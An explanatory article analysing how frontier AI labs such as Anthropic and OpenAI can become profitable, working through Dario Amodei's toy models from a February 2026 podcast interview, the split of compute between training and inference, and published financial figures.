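# Dario Amodei's account of how frontier AI labs can make money (Dwarkesh Podcast, February 2026)

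## The interview, the question and the accounting behind it

Frontier labs train AI models that are among the most capable available. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. They sell access to their models through subscriptions or by charging software developers for what they use. They spend their revenue, and a great deal of investors' money, mostly on compute, meaning the chips and data-centre capacity they buy or rent. At the start of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both losing money, and both had told investors that a profit was years away.

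On 13 February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a long interview with Anthropic's chief executive. Patel started his show in 2020 while studying computer science at the University of Texas, and has become one of the people AI researchers and the heads of technology companies go to for long, fairly technical conversations. He had interviewed Amodei once before, three years earlier. Amodei used to be a vice president of research at OpenAI. He left with colleagues, including his sister Daniela, who thought OpenAI was paying too little attention to safety (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*). In 2021 they founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company is a public benefit corporation, which under Delaware law has to balance its stockholders' financial interests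 against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public, gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI. The company still needs money, and Amodei told Patel that the pressure to survive economically while keeping its values was "just incredible".

Two consecutive parts of the interview concern money. In the first, which lasts about twelve minutes, Patel asks why Anthropic does not buy far more compute, and Amodei answers mainly that a lab can go bankrupt if it misjudges demand by a year. In the second, which lasts about half an hour and includes detours into robotics and pricing, Patel asks how AI labs will ever make a profit.

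Both questions draw on Amodei's phrase "country of geniuses in a data center". *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay, uses it to describe an AI model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work on a task alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed.

Amodei told Patel that he had a hunch this would arrive within one to two years, perhaps three, and that he was 90% confident it would arrive within ten. He also found it hard to see how the industry's revenue would not reach trillions of dollars before 2030. To Patel, this seemed inconsistent with Anthropic's spending. He argued that a company with those beliefs should want the biggest data centre it could get, and should not plan to take profits in 2028, when there would be most to reinvest in. He suggested that Amodei's position would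 suit someone who thought the trillions were ten years away, which Amodei said was not his view.

The financial puzzle would remain even if nobody expected AI to reach the level of geniuses. A lab earns its revenue from its current model, but its largest expense is training the next one. It has to keep training, because otherwise it falls behind and loses its customers. That expense has also kept multiplying. Amodei estimated that compute across the industry grows about threefold a year. So by the time a model has earned back its cost, the lab is already paying several times as much for its successor. Patel said the three leading firms are not making a profit and asked what would change that.

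### The terms, on one imaginary lab

An invented lab with round numbers can illustrate the terms. The lab uses compute for training and inference. Training means making new models, and it includes the earlier research experiments as well as the final training run. Inference means running finished models for customers, so every question a customer types uses a little compute. In the table, the lab counts its whole training bill as an expense in the year it pays the bill.

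| Billions of dollars | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from customers | 10 | 20 |
| Compute for inference | 4 | 8 |
| Compute for training | 7 | 21 |
| Staff, offices, sales | 2 | 4 |
| Operating loss | 3 | 13 |

The gross margin on inference is the share of revenue left after paying for the compute used to serve customers. In year 1 the lab keeps $6 billion of its $10 billion in revenue, a gross margin of 60%. If that margin were zero or negative, the lab could not become profitable through growth alone. Brian Jackson of the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that growth in usage might not easily make labs profitable, because each prompt is expensive to answer, while a Google search costs almost nothing. Patel is worried about the cost of training instead.

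Operating profit or loss is revenue minus all the costs of running the business, before financing items and tax. For year 1 that is 10 − 4 − 7 − 2, a loss of $3 billion. In year 2 the lab doubles its sales and keeps its gross margin at 60%, but it loses $13 billion because training costs tripled while revenue and all other costs doubled. If training had still cost $7 billion, the lab would have made an operating profit of $1 billion. Someone who looked only at the operating result would conclude that the business was getting worse, while someone who looked only at the gross margin would see no change.

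Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Suppose the imaginary lab's monthly sales grow by about 13% a month through year 1, from $0.4 billion in January to $1.5 billion in December. Sales for the year total about $10 billion, but the run-rate in December is $18 billion, which is that month's sales multiplied by twelve. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, and the gap between them is large because the firm is growing so fast. The run-rate also assumes that December's customers will keep buying at the same pace, which nobody has promised.

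The last distinction matters most for reading headlines about Anthropic. Labs have raised some of their money through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can later exchange for shares. If the imaginary lab borrowed $2 billion this way and those shares would now be worth $12 billion, it records the $10 billion increase as a loss. Its net loss for year 1 is then $13 billion, made up of $3 billion lost on operations and a $10 billion accounting charge that it has not paid to anyone. The charge matters to existing shareholders, who will own a smaller share of the company if the notes convert, but it has no bearing on whether selling AI is profitable. The charge also grows as investors become more optimistic about the lab.

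Anthropic's accounts for 2025 contain a large charge of this sort. The company had a net loss of $42 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion. About $34 billion of the net loss reflected a rise in the estimated value of financing that could later become shares, according to Dina (2026) in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, which summarises Reuters reports on a draft of the share prospectus. The gap was wider in the first half of 2026, when Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*.

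Companies often also publish an adjusted operating income, which leaves out some costs of their choosing, most commonly staff pay in shares. If half of the imaginary lab's $2 billion for staff, offices and sales were pay in shares, its adjusted operating loss in year 1 would be $2 billion instead of $3 billion. The adjustment can also turn a loss into a profit. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives Anthropic an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion for that same half-year.

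### Anthropic in February 2026

Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the beginning of the year. He said it had grown tenfold every year, from nothing to $100 million in 2023, then to $1 billion in 2024 and $9 or 10 billion in 2025. These figures match the company's run-rates, though a listener could easily take them for annual sales. By Dina's account, revenue over the whole of 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, less than half the number in the interview. Measured this way, revenue still rose about twelvefold that year.

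The day before the interview appeared, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $30 billion in a round led by the Singaporean sovereign wealth fund GIC and the investment firm Coatue. The round valued the company at $380 billion, including the new money. Anthropic also reported run-rate revenue of $14 billion, up some $4 billion in about six weeks. Investors were paying roughly 27 times that run-rate, or more than 80 times Anthropic's 2025 revenue. That price only makes sense if they expect revenue to grow far larger and a good part of it to eventually become profit.

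Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, three times the 2024 figure and about $1.60 for every dollar of revenue. Its operating loss had grown from $2.98 billion the year before. Hardly anyone outside the company and its backers could have known these numbers when the interview came out, because they only became public with the draft prospectus in September. In February the public had only leaked forecasts, including the 2028 profit plan that Patel cited.

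That plan dates from the summer of 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI each gave investors a financial road map. *The Wall Street Journal* obtained the documents in November. *Anthropic set to become profitable before OpenAI amid AI race* (2025) reports that Anthropic expected to break even by 2028. OpenAI expected an operating loss of about $74 billion that year, roughly three quarters of its revenue, and no profit until 2030. Patel found Anthropic's plan too cautious for a man with Amodei's beliefs, and OpenAI's plan was closer to what he was describing.

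In January 2026 Anthropic revised its forecasts, projecting revenue of up to $18 billion in 2026 and $55 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *Anthropic Hikes 2026 Revenue Forecast 20%* (2026). But the costs of training and running models were growing faster, and Anthropic moved the year in which it expected positive cash flow from 2027 to 2028. Positive cash flow is different from profit. Pay in shares reduces profit but uses no cash, while buying equipment uses cash immediately but reduces profit over the years the equipment lasts. Both were now forecast for 2028, which may be why people tend to speak of a single plan.

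The forecasts do not all agree. Fortune reported that Anthropic had told investors in August 2025 that it could bring in as much as $26 billion in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with $18 billion being a 20% increase on the summer's forecast. The most likely explanation seems to be that the $26 billion was a run-rate for the end of the year. People use the word "revenue" loosely for companies growing this fast.

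Amodei described the 2028 date as the company's best attempt to tell investors something useful under great uncertainty, and said Anthropic could be profitable in 2026 if revenue grew fast enough. Within months, Anthropic was projecting an operating profit for the June quarter, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic On Track for First Operating Profit as Revenue Surges* called a sharp reversal of the earlier guidance.

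### Toy numbers and Anthropic's numbers

Most of the figures in Amodei's explanation of profit are made up, and he said so. "I'm just trying to make a toy model here," he told Patel. He also called the numbers "stylized facts", an economist's term for statements that keep the broad pattern and drop the detail. When Patel pushed on how much of its compute a lab should devote to research, Amodei asked him to put Anthropic aside, because he did not want to disclose information about it. He may have been careful because bankers already expected the company to go public as soon as late that year.

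Besides giving Anthropic's revenue history, Amodei said that the company was spending somewhat less on compute than some of its rivals, and that selling mainly to businesses gave it steadier revenue and better margins than selling to consumers. But he did not say what those margins were, how Anthropic divided its compute between training and inference, or how much compute it had bought. Patel tried to estimate the amount of compute. He reckoned that if it kept tripling, Anthropic would have 10 gigawatts by 2027 or 2028, which at about $10 billion a gigawatt came to $100 billion a year. Amodei again declined to give exact figures, and said only that Patel's were too small.

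## How each model can make money while the company loses it

"Each model makes money, but the company loses money," Amodei said in answer to Patel's question about profit. He gave the example of a hypothetical lab that spent $1 billion last year to train a model. This year the model brings in $4 billion from customers and costs $1 billion to run, so after training costs it has made $2 billion. But the lab is also spending $10 billion this year to train the next model, so it takes in $4 billion, spends $11 billion and loses $7 billion.

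The two results use the same revenue and differ only in which training cost they include. The $2 billion profit includes what the lab paid last year to train the model now earning that revenue. The $7 billion loss instead includes what the lab is spending this year on a model that has not earned any revenue yet.

A formula makes it easier to change the numbers. Let C be the cost of training the current model, kC what that model returns after inference costs, and gC the cost of training the next one. Then:

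- the model's lifetime profit is (k − 1)C
- the company's result for the year is (k − g)C

In Amodei's example, C is $1 billion, k is 3 and g is 10. The gap between the two results is (g − 1)C, the increase in training cost from one model to the next.

| Cost of the next model | g | Model's lifetime profit | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 10 | $2 billion | −$7 billion |
| $3 billion | 3 | $2 billion | 0 |
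| $1 billion | 1 | $2 billion | +$2 billion |

The current model and its customers are the same in every row. At a g of 3 the company breaks even, and at a g of 1 it earns what the model earns. Amodei expects g to fall eventually, since training costs cannot grow faster than the economy forever. If k and g stay at 3 and 10 instead, the loss grows tenfold with each generation, from $7 billion to $70 billion to $700 billion.

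Labs' actual spending is growing more slowly than a g of 10 implies, at a rate closer to Amodei's own threefold estimate for the industry. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Those figures include inference, so training may have grown at a somewhat different rate. But if g is about 3, a lab with Amodei's k of 3 should roughly break even before paying its staff. Anthropic spent far more on compute than it earned in 2025, so its k was probably well below 3.

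### The 2025 version

Amodei had been using this example since at least the summer of 2025. In July he gave it to Alex Kantrowitz, in *AI’s Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism* (2025), and warned that the numbers were not even close to Anthropic's. In August he repeated it to John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, on Collison's podcast *Cheeky Pint*.

In Amodei's example, a lab trains a model for $100 million in 2023. The model earns $200 million in 2024, while the lab spends $1 billion on its successor. The successor earns $2 billion in 2025, while the lab spends $10 billion on the next model. The company's annual loss grows from $100 million to $800 million to $8 billion, and Amodei said that, viewed conventionally, "it looks like it's getting worse and worse". Yet each of the first two models brought in twice what it cost to train. He compared the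 lab to an investor who is earning money from one company while founding another that needs far more.

The growth rate is the same in both versions, but the return is different. In the 2025 version, each model's revenue was twice its training cost, and Amodei asked Collison to assume that the model made a profit even after the cost of inference. That is a large assumption, because k is revenue as a multiple of training cost, times the gross margin on inference. A model that brings in twice its training cost therefore has a k of 1 at a 50% margin, where it breaks even, and loses money at any lower margin. The 2026 version uses a revenue multiple of 4 and a gross margin of 75%, which gives a k of 3. At that revenue multiple, the model would be profitable at any margin above 25%.

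Neither version gives the actual returns on Anthropic's own models. Collison suggested that models were paying back their cost in nine to twelve months. Amodei declined to make "any specific claims" but said the business looked very viable model by model. Dubach, in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, objects that the argument depends on every generation repeating the same return. Customers who paid for the step from a $100 million model to a $1 billion model may not value the next step enough to cover its $10 billion cost.

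By the end of 2025, the imaginary lab has lost $8.9 billion in total, and its finances depend heavily on its newest model. If the $10 billion model also earns twice what it cost, and its successor costs another $10 billion instead of $100 billion, the lab makes $10 billion in 2026 and recovers all its losses. But 90% of the $11.1 billion it has spent on training went into this model, which has had no sales yet. The two earlier models made a combined profit of $1.1 billion, which would cover little of the loss if the third failed. Amodei acknowledged this risk in both 2025 interviews, describing it as a one-time loss after which the business would return to its earlier size. A lab that had borrowed the $10 billion might not survive that loss.

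### Investment or upkeep

Patel accepted the arithmetic for a single model but objected that nobody can own just the model. He said that a large part of being a frontier lab is training the next model, and that a lab that stopped would make a profit for two months and then lose its margins because it would no longer have the best model.

Amodei agreed that training the next model is part of the business, and had said much the same a few minutes earlier. This is a change from July 2025, when he told Kantrowitz that a company that stopped investing in the next model would probably still have a viable business with its existing ones.

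The two positions imply different kinds of business. One is like a restaurant chain that is opening ten new restaurants. It may report a loss, but if it stopped building, the existing restaurants would go on earning, so the spending is an investment and it makes sense to look at those restaurants separately. The other is like a haulage firm that has to replace its lorries every few years. That spending is upkeep, so the firm can't leave it out when it claims to be profitable.

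In Amodei's example, the current model earns $3 billion a year after inference costs. If training is an investment, the lab can cancel the $10 billion project and keep earning that $3 billion a year. But if Patel is right about the two months, the lab would earn about $500 million more after cancelling, and then very little.

Most training spending is probably part upkeep and part investment in growth. Suppose the lab must spend hC on the next model to keep its present revenue. Its profit after upkeep is then (k − h)C, and anything it spends above hC is an investment in growth. The underlying business is sound if h is less than k. Some of the $10 billion must be paying for growth, because in the 2025 version revenue rises tenfold when the new model arrives. But h depends mostly on what rivals spend, so no single lab can lower its h by choice. If rivals all triple their training budgets, a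 lab that keeps its own budget flat will fall behind, however good its current model is.

Anthropic seems to see its position in much this way. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's share prospectus to mean that it will lose to its rivals unless it can "close the loop" by having its AI take over the work of building better AI. Anthropic would have no reason to say this if it could survive on its current models.

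It is harder to say how quickly a lab would lose its margins. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by about four months, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in Novaknown's *Rented AI Is the 1960s Computer Utility, and Your Laptop Wins* (2026). Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, argues that individual models are commodities even if the labs that stay ahead are not, and estimates that the price of any fixed level of capability falls about tenfold a year. At that rate, the price drops by nearly a third in two months. A lab with a gross margin of 30% would have no margin left by then, which happens to match Patel's figure. A lab with Amodei's 75% would last about seven months. Both would last somewhat longer than this, because prices fall partly because of efficiency gains, which the lab could also use to cut its own running costs.

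Customers also don't leave the moment something better or cheaper appears. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months, but that switching costs last longer. Its example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which large customers have built into their compliance procedures and the systems that test and release their software. The venture investors at Foundamental are less convinced. Amodei had told Collison that a lab resembles a drug company whose first success pays for ten more drugs. Foundamental's *Are AI Companies Airlines In Disguise?* argues that the comparison fails without patents or switching costs. A drug company can stop doing research and still sell its patented drugs for years.

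Sales of older models offer some evidence that two months is too short. In August 2026 the analyst Kyle Chan circulated a chart in which Fable, Anthropic's most capable model, brought in only 11% of the company's revenue. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath Palihapitiya flags a payback problem for frontier AI labs* (2026) reports that Palihapitiya, an investor, took this as bad news because the most expensive models would take a long time to pay for themselves if few customers wanted them. But if the chart is right, customers were still paying for models that were no longer Anthropic's best. Those sales lengthen the older models' selling life and raise their k, even while they delay the return on the newest model. The chart is weaker evidence about a lab that has stopped training altogether, since some customers may stay with an older model partly because they expect to move to its successor.

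### What counts towards k

In Amodei's example, the model sells for a full year. At $3 billion a year it clears $250 million a month, so it earns back the $1 billion spent on it in four months, and everything after that is profit. If a rival's model displaced it after four months, k would be 1. If that happened after two months, k would be 0.5 and the lab would lose half of what it spent.

Failed training runs also lower k. If one project in three produces nothing the lab can sell, the lab spends $1.5 billion for every $1 billion model it brings to market, and k falls from 3 to 2. If half the projects fail, k is 1.5. A lab that calculated the return on its released models alone would miss this, just as leaving out failed companies makes venture capital returns look better than they are.

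Research experiments make the largest difference, because labs spend far more on them than on the training runs that produce finished models. Denain and Wu (2026) compared the two for three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, only 9.6% of it on the final runs for released models. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending when they listed their shares. At all three companies, the rest went on experiments, generating training data, and models that were never released.

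The cost of training a model can vary by a factor of about ten, depending on what one includes. Amodei did not say which cost he meant by his $1 billion. If he meant only the final run, a k of 3 would be easy to reach but would not mean much, because the lab would still have to pay for the experiments. Leaving them out of C makes the model look more profitable without changing the company's profit. To use the formula to get from the model's profit to the company's, C has to include all the research, even the research that led nowhere.

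### Whether GPT-5 earned back its cost

In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) of Epoch AI tried to measure the return on an actual model, OpenAI's GPT-5. They chose it because more of OpenAI's finances had leaked than any other company's. They published in January and revised their figures in March, mainly to raise their estimate of inference costs. OpenAI does not report revenue by model, so they counted all of the company's revenue from GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 until GPT-5.2 replaced it on 11 December.

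OpenAI's monthly revenue passed $1 billion in July and reached about $1.7 billion by the end of the year. Assuming smooth growth between the two, Sevilla and colleagues estimated revenue of about $6 billion for the four months. They based the cost of inference on a reported gross margin of 33% for the whole of 2025, which implies that running the models cost $8.8 billion that year. GPT-5's period was assigned a share of that cost in proportion to its revenue, which came to a little over $4 billion, including the cost of serving people who use ChatGPT free. That left a gross profit of about $2 billion, almost all of which was spent on non-research staff, marketing and offices.

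The development cost is more of a guess. Sevilla and colleagues put OpenAI's total research and development spending in 2025 at $15 billion, including $8.3 billion for compute, $4.6 billion for staff and $1 billion for data. They assumed that work on GPT-5 began when OpenAI released its previous major model, o3, in April, and counted all the company's research spending from then until August, which came to about $5 billion. GPT-5 therefore returned roughly 40 cents for each dollar of development, a k of 0.4, compared with 3 in Amodei's example.

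The $5 billion may be slightly too high. Sevilla and colleagues assumed that research spending was growing 2.3-fold a year and that 35% of the year's total fell between April and August. Steady growth at that rate would put the share closer to 29%, or $4.3 billion, and would raise k to just under 0.5.

Which research to count towards GPT-5 is also debatable. Some of what OpenAI spent in those months must have gone towards later models, so counting all of it overstates GPT-5's cost. But some of what made GPT-5 good came from earlier work on o1 and o3, and leaving that out understates the cost. One alternative is to charge GPT-5 for the research OpenAI did exactly a year before each sale, which is the delay in Amodei's example. At the same growth rate, that would be about $2.7 billion. GPT-5 still wouldn't cover this on the central estimate, but it would about break even at a gross margin of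 45%, the top of the estimated range.

GPT-5 failed to recover $5 billion mainly because its selling life was only four months. At around $500 million a month, it would have needed ten. Sevilla and colleagues blame competition, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken the GPT-5 base model within three months. But most of OpenAI's customers presumably moved to GPT-5.2 and kept paying, so ending GPT-5's account in December is a little harsh.

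A later estimate in the paper's notes allows for this by extending the account to February 2026 and adding GPT-5.2. This raises the gross profit to about $4 billion and the development cost to more than $7 billion, so k was at most a little under 0.6. According to the notes, the group might break even with another three months of sales. That looks optimistic, since three more months at February's rate would have raised the gross profit only to about $6 billion.

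OpenAI's audited results for 2025 became public after Sevilla and colleagues made their estimate. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives revenue of $13.07 billion, almost exactly the figure used in the estimate. Total costs were $34 billion, but the estimates for inference and research add up to only about $24 billion. It is hard to explain the remaining $10 billion by marketing, administration and the share of revenue that OpenAI owes Microsoft. If some of it was spent on research or inference, GPT-5 did worse than the estimate suggests.

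A cruder version of this calculation for Anthropic uses whole years instead of single models. Epoch AI, drawing on reporting by The Information, puts the company's spending on training in 2025 at $4.1 billion. Its total bill for compute and infrastructure was $7.33 billion, which leaves about $3.2 billion for serving customers. Those customers paid nearly $4.6 billion, so Anthropic made a gross profit of roughly $1.4 billion, to be compared with the cost of its training in 2024. Its entire compute bill in 2024 was about $2.4 billion, so k was at least 0.6. If the company divided its compute in 2024 as it did in 2025, k was about 1, and the models roughly paid for their own training. This estimate mixes leaked figures with ones from the draft prospectus, so I would not trust it beyond the first digit.

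Even a k of 1 does not include staff costs. Neither version of Amodei's example counts people or buildings, which he told Kantrowitz were not a large cost overall. In 2025 Anthropic's costs other than compute and infrastructure came to about $5.3 billion, more than it spent on training.

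## How a lab divides its compute between training and customers

Amodei also gave Patel a model of a lab's finances for one year. The lab spends $100 billion on compute, half to serve customers and half to train models. Customers pay $150 billion, which leaves a profit of $50 billion. Amodei said he was projecting these economics "a year or two" ahead. He first assumed only that the gross margin on inference would exceed 50%, but the figures he then chose imply two thirds, because $100 billion of the $150 billion remains after paying for the compute used to serve customers.

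Let C now stand for the lab's whole compute bill for the year, t for the share of it that goes to training, and m for the gross margin. Customers use (1 − t)C of compute, which is a fraction 1 − m of what they pay. Then:

- revenue is (1 − t)C / (1 − m)
- profit is revenue minus C, which simplifies to C(m − t) / (1 − m)

The lab therefore makes a profit exactly when t is below m, however large its compute bill is. With Amodei's margin of two thirds and a bill of $100 billion, the results are:

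| Training share | Compute for customers | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $70 billion | $210 billion | $110 billion |
| 50% | $50 billion | $150 billion | $50 billion |
| 67% | $33 billion | $100 billion | 0 |
| 80% | $20 billion | $60 billion | −$40 billion |

Every $1 billion of compute that the lab moves from customers to training costs it $3 billion in revenue. It pays for the compute either way, so its profit also falls by $3 billion. At a gross margin of 80% the same move would cost $5 billion. As a lab's gross margin rises, it loses more revenue for each dollar of compute it moves to training.

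The rule also fits the lab in Amodei's earlier example, which lost $7 billion. That lab spent $11 billion on compute, 91% of it on training, and had a gross margin of 75%. Cutting its training budget to $3 billion would have reduced training's share of compute spending to 75% and eliminated the loss.

### What the model leaves out

Compute is the only cost in the model, so staff, offices and sales have to be paid for out of the $50 billion profit. If other costs take up a fraction f of revenue, the lab profits only when t is below (m − f)/(1 − f). With m at two thirds, other costs equal to a fifth of revenue lower the limit on training from 67% to 58%. If they equal a third of revenue, the limit falls to 50% and Amodei's profit disappears.

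Anthropic's other costs are higher than that. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure and had revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Its operating loss was $693 million, so everything else must have cost about $8 billion, or half of revenue. Part of that was pay in shares, and these other costs should fall as a fraction of revenue if revenue keeps growing faster than the payroll. If they stayed at half, a lab with Amodei's margin would have to keep training below about 34% of its compute to make a profit.

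Some of the other costs are specific to selling AI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their cloud services and keep part of the money. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts their share at $360 million in 2025, or 8% of Anthropic's revenue. Labs also serve free users. If a fifth of the compute that Amodei sets aside for customers went to them, revenue would drop to $120 billion and profit to $20 billion.

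A split between training and customers also leaves out the compute that a lab's own staff use. In Invest Like the Best's *Krishna Rao* (2026), a May interview, Anthropic's chief financial officer described how the company allocates compute between model development, internal use and customers. Rao said that Anthropic could serve "billions of dollars of revenue" with the compute it gives its employees, according to the transcript in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion Al Compute Commitment*. This compute belongs with training when it speeds up research and with overhead when it doesn't.

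### Why Amodei expects about half

Amodei argued that a lab cannot survive by spending all its compute on training or all of it on serving customers. A lab that only trained models would have no revenue, so it could not raise money or sign contracts for the next year's compute, and a lab that only served customers would fall behind and lose them. Splits between these extremes still allow a very wide range of outcomes. The labs in the first and last rows of the table are both well away from the extremes, but one makes $110 billion and the other loses $40 billion.

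Patel objected that Amodei was treating 50% as a constant. He said that if AI is progressing fast and more compute makes it progress faster, a lab should use more than half of its compute for training and not make a profit.

Amodei replied that training has log returns, meaning that each equal gain in capability requires multiplying compute by the same factor. Raising the training share from 50% to 70% multiplies the training budget by only 1.4. He thought the lab might gain more by spending the extra $20 billion on serving customers or hiring better engineers. He expected labs to settle on a substantial training share, neither 5% nor 95%, and said that 50% was not exactly Anthropic's target.

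If returns to training compute are logarithmic, multiplying the training budget by 1.4 gives ln 1.4 / ln 3, or 31%, of the gain from tripling it. Compute across the industry grows about threefold a year, so this increase equals a little under four months of growth. The lab gives up $60 billion in revenue to get it, which turns a $50 billion profit into a $10 billion loss. It also cannot repeat the move many times, because even a lab that stopped serving customers altogether would only double its original training budget.

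A four-month lead could still be worth a lot. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about that much, according to the Epoch AI estimate cited earlier, and customers pay a good deal more for the closed ones. But this comparison somewhat overstates the value of extra compute, because labs also improve through better methods. A 1.4-fold advantage in compute alone is therefore worth less than four months of overall progress.

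It is also unclear whether log returns describe what the extra $20 billion would buy. Amodei's evidence comes from training individual models, through pre-training, the first and broadest stage, and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. But labs spend most of their training budgets on experiments.

In August 2026, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, told Dwarkesh Patel (no relation) in *Dylan Patel* that labs had so far used about 50% of their compute for research, 10% for developing the models they release and 40% for inference. He said that Anthropic pre-trained its Mythos model for about two months on less than 200 megawatts, a small part of its capacity, and that larger runs are hard to coordinate. A lab in that position would probably use most of an extra $20 billion to test more ideas, and the returns to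 that could diminish faster or slower than those to a bigger training run.

### What fixes the share

Suppose log returns do hold for the whole training budget. The lab still has to decide what a gain in capability is worth. Let V be the value to the lab, in dollars, of multiplying its training compute by e, or about 2.7. This includes future sales and any customers it keeps by staying ahead of rivals. The total value of training is then V ln(tC), plus a constant, and one more dollar of training adds V/(tC). One more dollar of compute for customers brings in 1/(1 − m) of revenue, or $3 at Amodei's margin. The lab does best when the two are equal, which happens when

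tC = (1 − m)V

If V is $150 billion, a lab with a $100 billion compute budget should spend half of it, $50 billion, on training. Because C does not appear on the right-hand side, the lab should still spend $50 billion on training if it grows until it pays $1 trillion a year for compute and V stays the same. That is 5% of the total, a share Amodei had ruled out. With log returns alone, the amount a lab should spend on training stays fixed as the lab grows, so the share shrinks.

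For the share to stay the same, V has to grow in proportion to C. There is good reason to expect roughly this, because a lab trains a model once and can then run any number of copies, which Epoch AI calls the "train-once-deploy-many" property. Improving the model makes every copy better, so an improvement that lets a lab charge 10% more is worth ten times as much to a lab with ten times the sales.

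V could also grow more slowly than the business, for example if existing models are already good enough for most of what customers want, and the share would then fall. If AI begins to do much of the research itself, V could grow faster than the business, and the share would rise.

With V at $150 billion, the value that justifies Amodei's 50% share for training, he was right to reject 70%, but by a small margin. The extra training would be worth V ln 1.4, or about $50 billion, and would reduce revenue by $60 billion. If V were above about $178 billion, 70% would be better than 50%. If V were $200 billion, a third higher than in Amodei's case, the best share would be two thirds, even though the lab would then make no profit.

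Amodei stressed that he meant diminishing returns once a lab is already spending $50 billion a year. Patel's reply was in effect an argument about V. He said that the return on a genius could be quite high even with diminishing returns, and that a company makes a profit when others can do more with the money than it can, which is hard to reconcile with being about to build a country of geniuses. Amodei answered that, across the industry, the training share would settle below the gross margin. This may well happen, but it does not follow from log returns, and he gave no estimate of what a further gain in capability would be worth.

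Another way to estimate the share is to find the split that achieves a given level of performance with the least total compute. A lab can often use more compute to train a model and less to run it, or the reverse, and get the same performance. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* lists estimates by Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) of how much compute different techniques let a lab shift this way. With tree search, in which a model explores many possible moves before choosing one, a lab can use about 40 times less compute for training if it uses about 40 times more for inference. When reducing one by some factor means increasing the other by the same factor, total compute is lowest when the lab uses equal amounts for both.

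With repeated sampling, a model makes many attempts and a test that takes little compute picks out a good one. A millionfold increase in inference compute can then replace a thousandfold increase in training compute. At that rate, the split that needs the least total compute puts two thirds of it in training. Both results are in the range Amodei had in mind, but the estimates are for each technique at its limit, so the rate may differ before that point. They also cover the training of a particular model but not the research behind it.

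### The split at OpenAI and Anthropic

Epoch AI's researchers have pieced together rough figures for both companies from leaks and press reports.

| Billions of dollars | Training | Inference | Training share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 8.3 | 8.8 | 49% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 60% |

The 2024 inference figure for OpenAI is a reported $6.8 billion in cloud spending minus the part spent on research. Epoch AI derived Anthropic's $2.7 billion from a reported gross margin of 40%. Using Anthropic's full $7.33 billion bill for compute and infrastructure instead would give a training share of 56%.

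Neither lab met Amodei's rule in 2025. Anthropic's training share was well above its 40% margin, and OpenAI's training share was 49%, above its 33% margin. OpenAI was already splitting its compute almost evenly between training and customers, so by then its margin was more of a problem than its training share.

Anthropic has not published its split for 2026, but its revenue and compute spending are enough to tell whether t was below m. Revenue divided by compute spending equals (1 − t)/(1 − m), which is greater than 1 exactly when t is below m. In the first half of 2026 the ratio was 1.82, so Anthropic passed Amodei's test. It made an operating loss only because of costs that his model leaves out.

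The research firm Sacra gives a ratio of revenue to compute spending of 2.08 for the second quarter, close to the ratio calculated from Dylan Patel's figures. If a lab uses 60% of its compute for training and has a gross margin of 80%, its revenue should be twice its compute bill. Dwarkesh Patel reported a margin of roughly 80% for Anthropic's newest models in August.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic's customers seemed likely to need nearly all of its new capacity. Dylan Patel told Dwarkesh Patel that adding $60 billion of revenue at the last reported margins would take about four more gigawatts of compute, even if the research fleet did not grow. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If 60% of that was for training, adding four gigawatts for inference would have cut training's share of the total to about a sixth.

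But his forecast assumed revenue of $15 million per megawatt of inference, and by August he estimated that Anthropic was earning up to $50 million per megawatt. At that rate, the same $60 billion in revenue requires only 1.2 gigawatts. Higher revenue per megawatt allowed Anthropic to serve far more demand without giving up most of its research compute.

### Whether training is taking a larger share

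Patel (2026), in *Why smarter AI models could drive up compute prices 10x*, noted that OpenAI used only a quarter of its compute for inference in 2024. He thought the share was probably near 50% by August 2026, if not higher, but that labs would rather not let it rise. He argued that they want revenue mainly to help pay for the next model, and that a lab that spends most of its compute on customers is behaving like a cloud provider.

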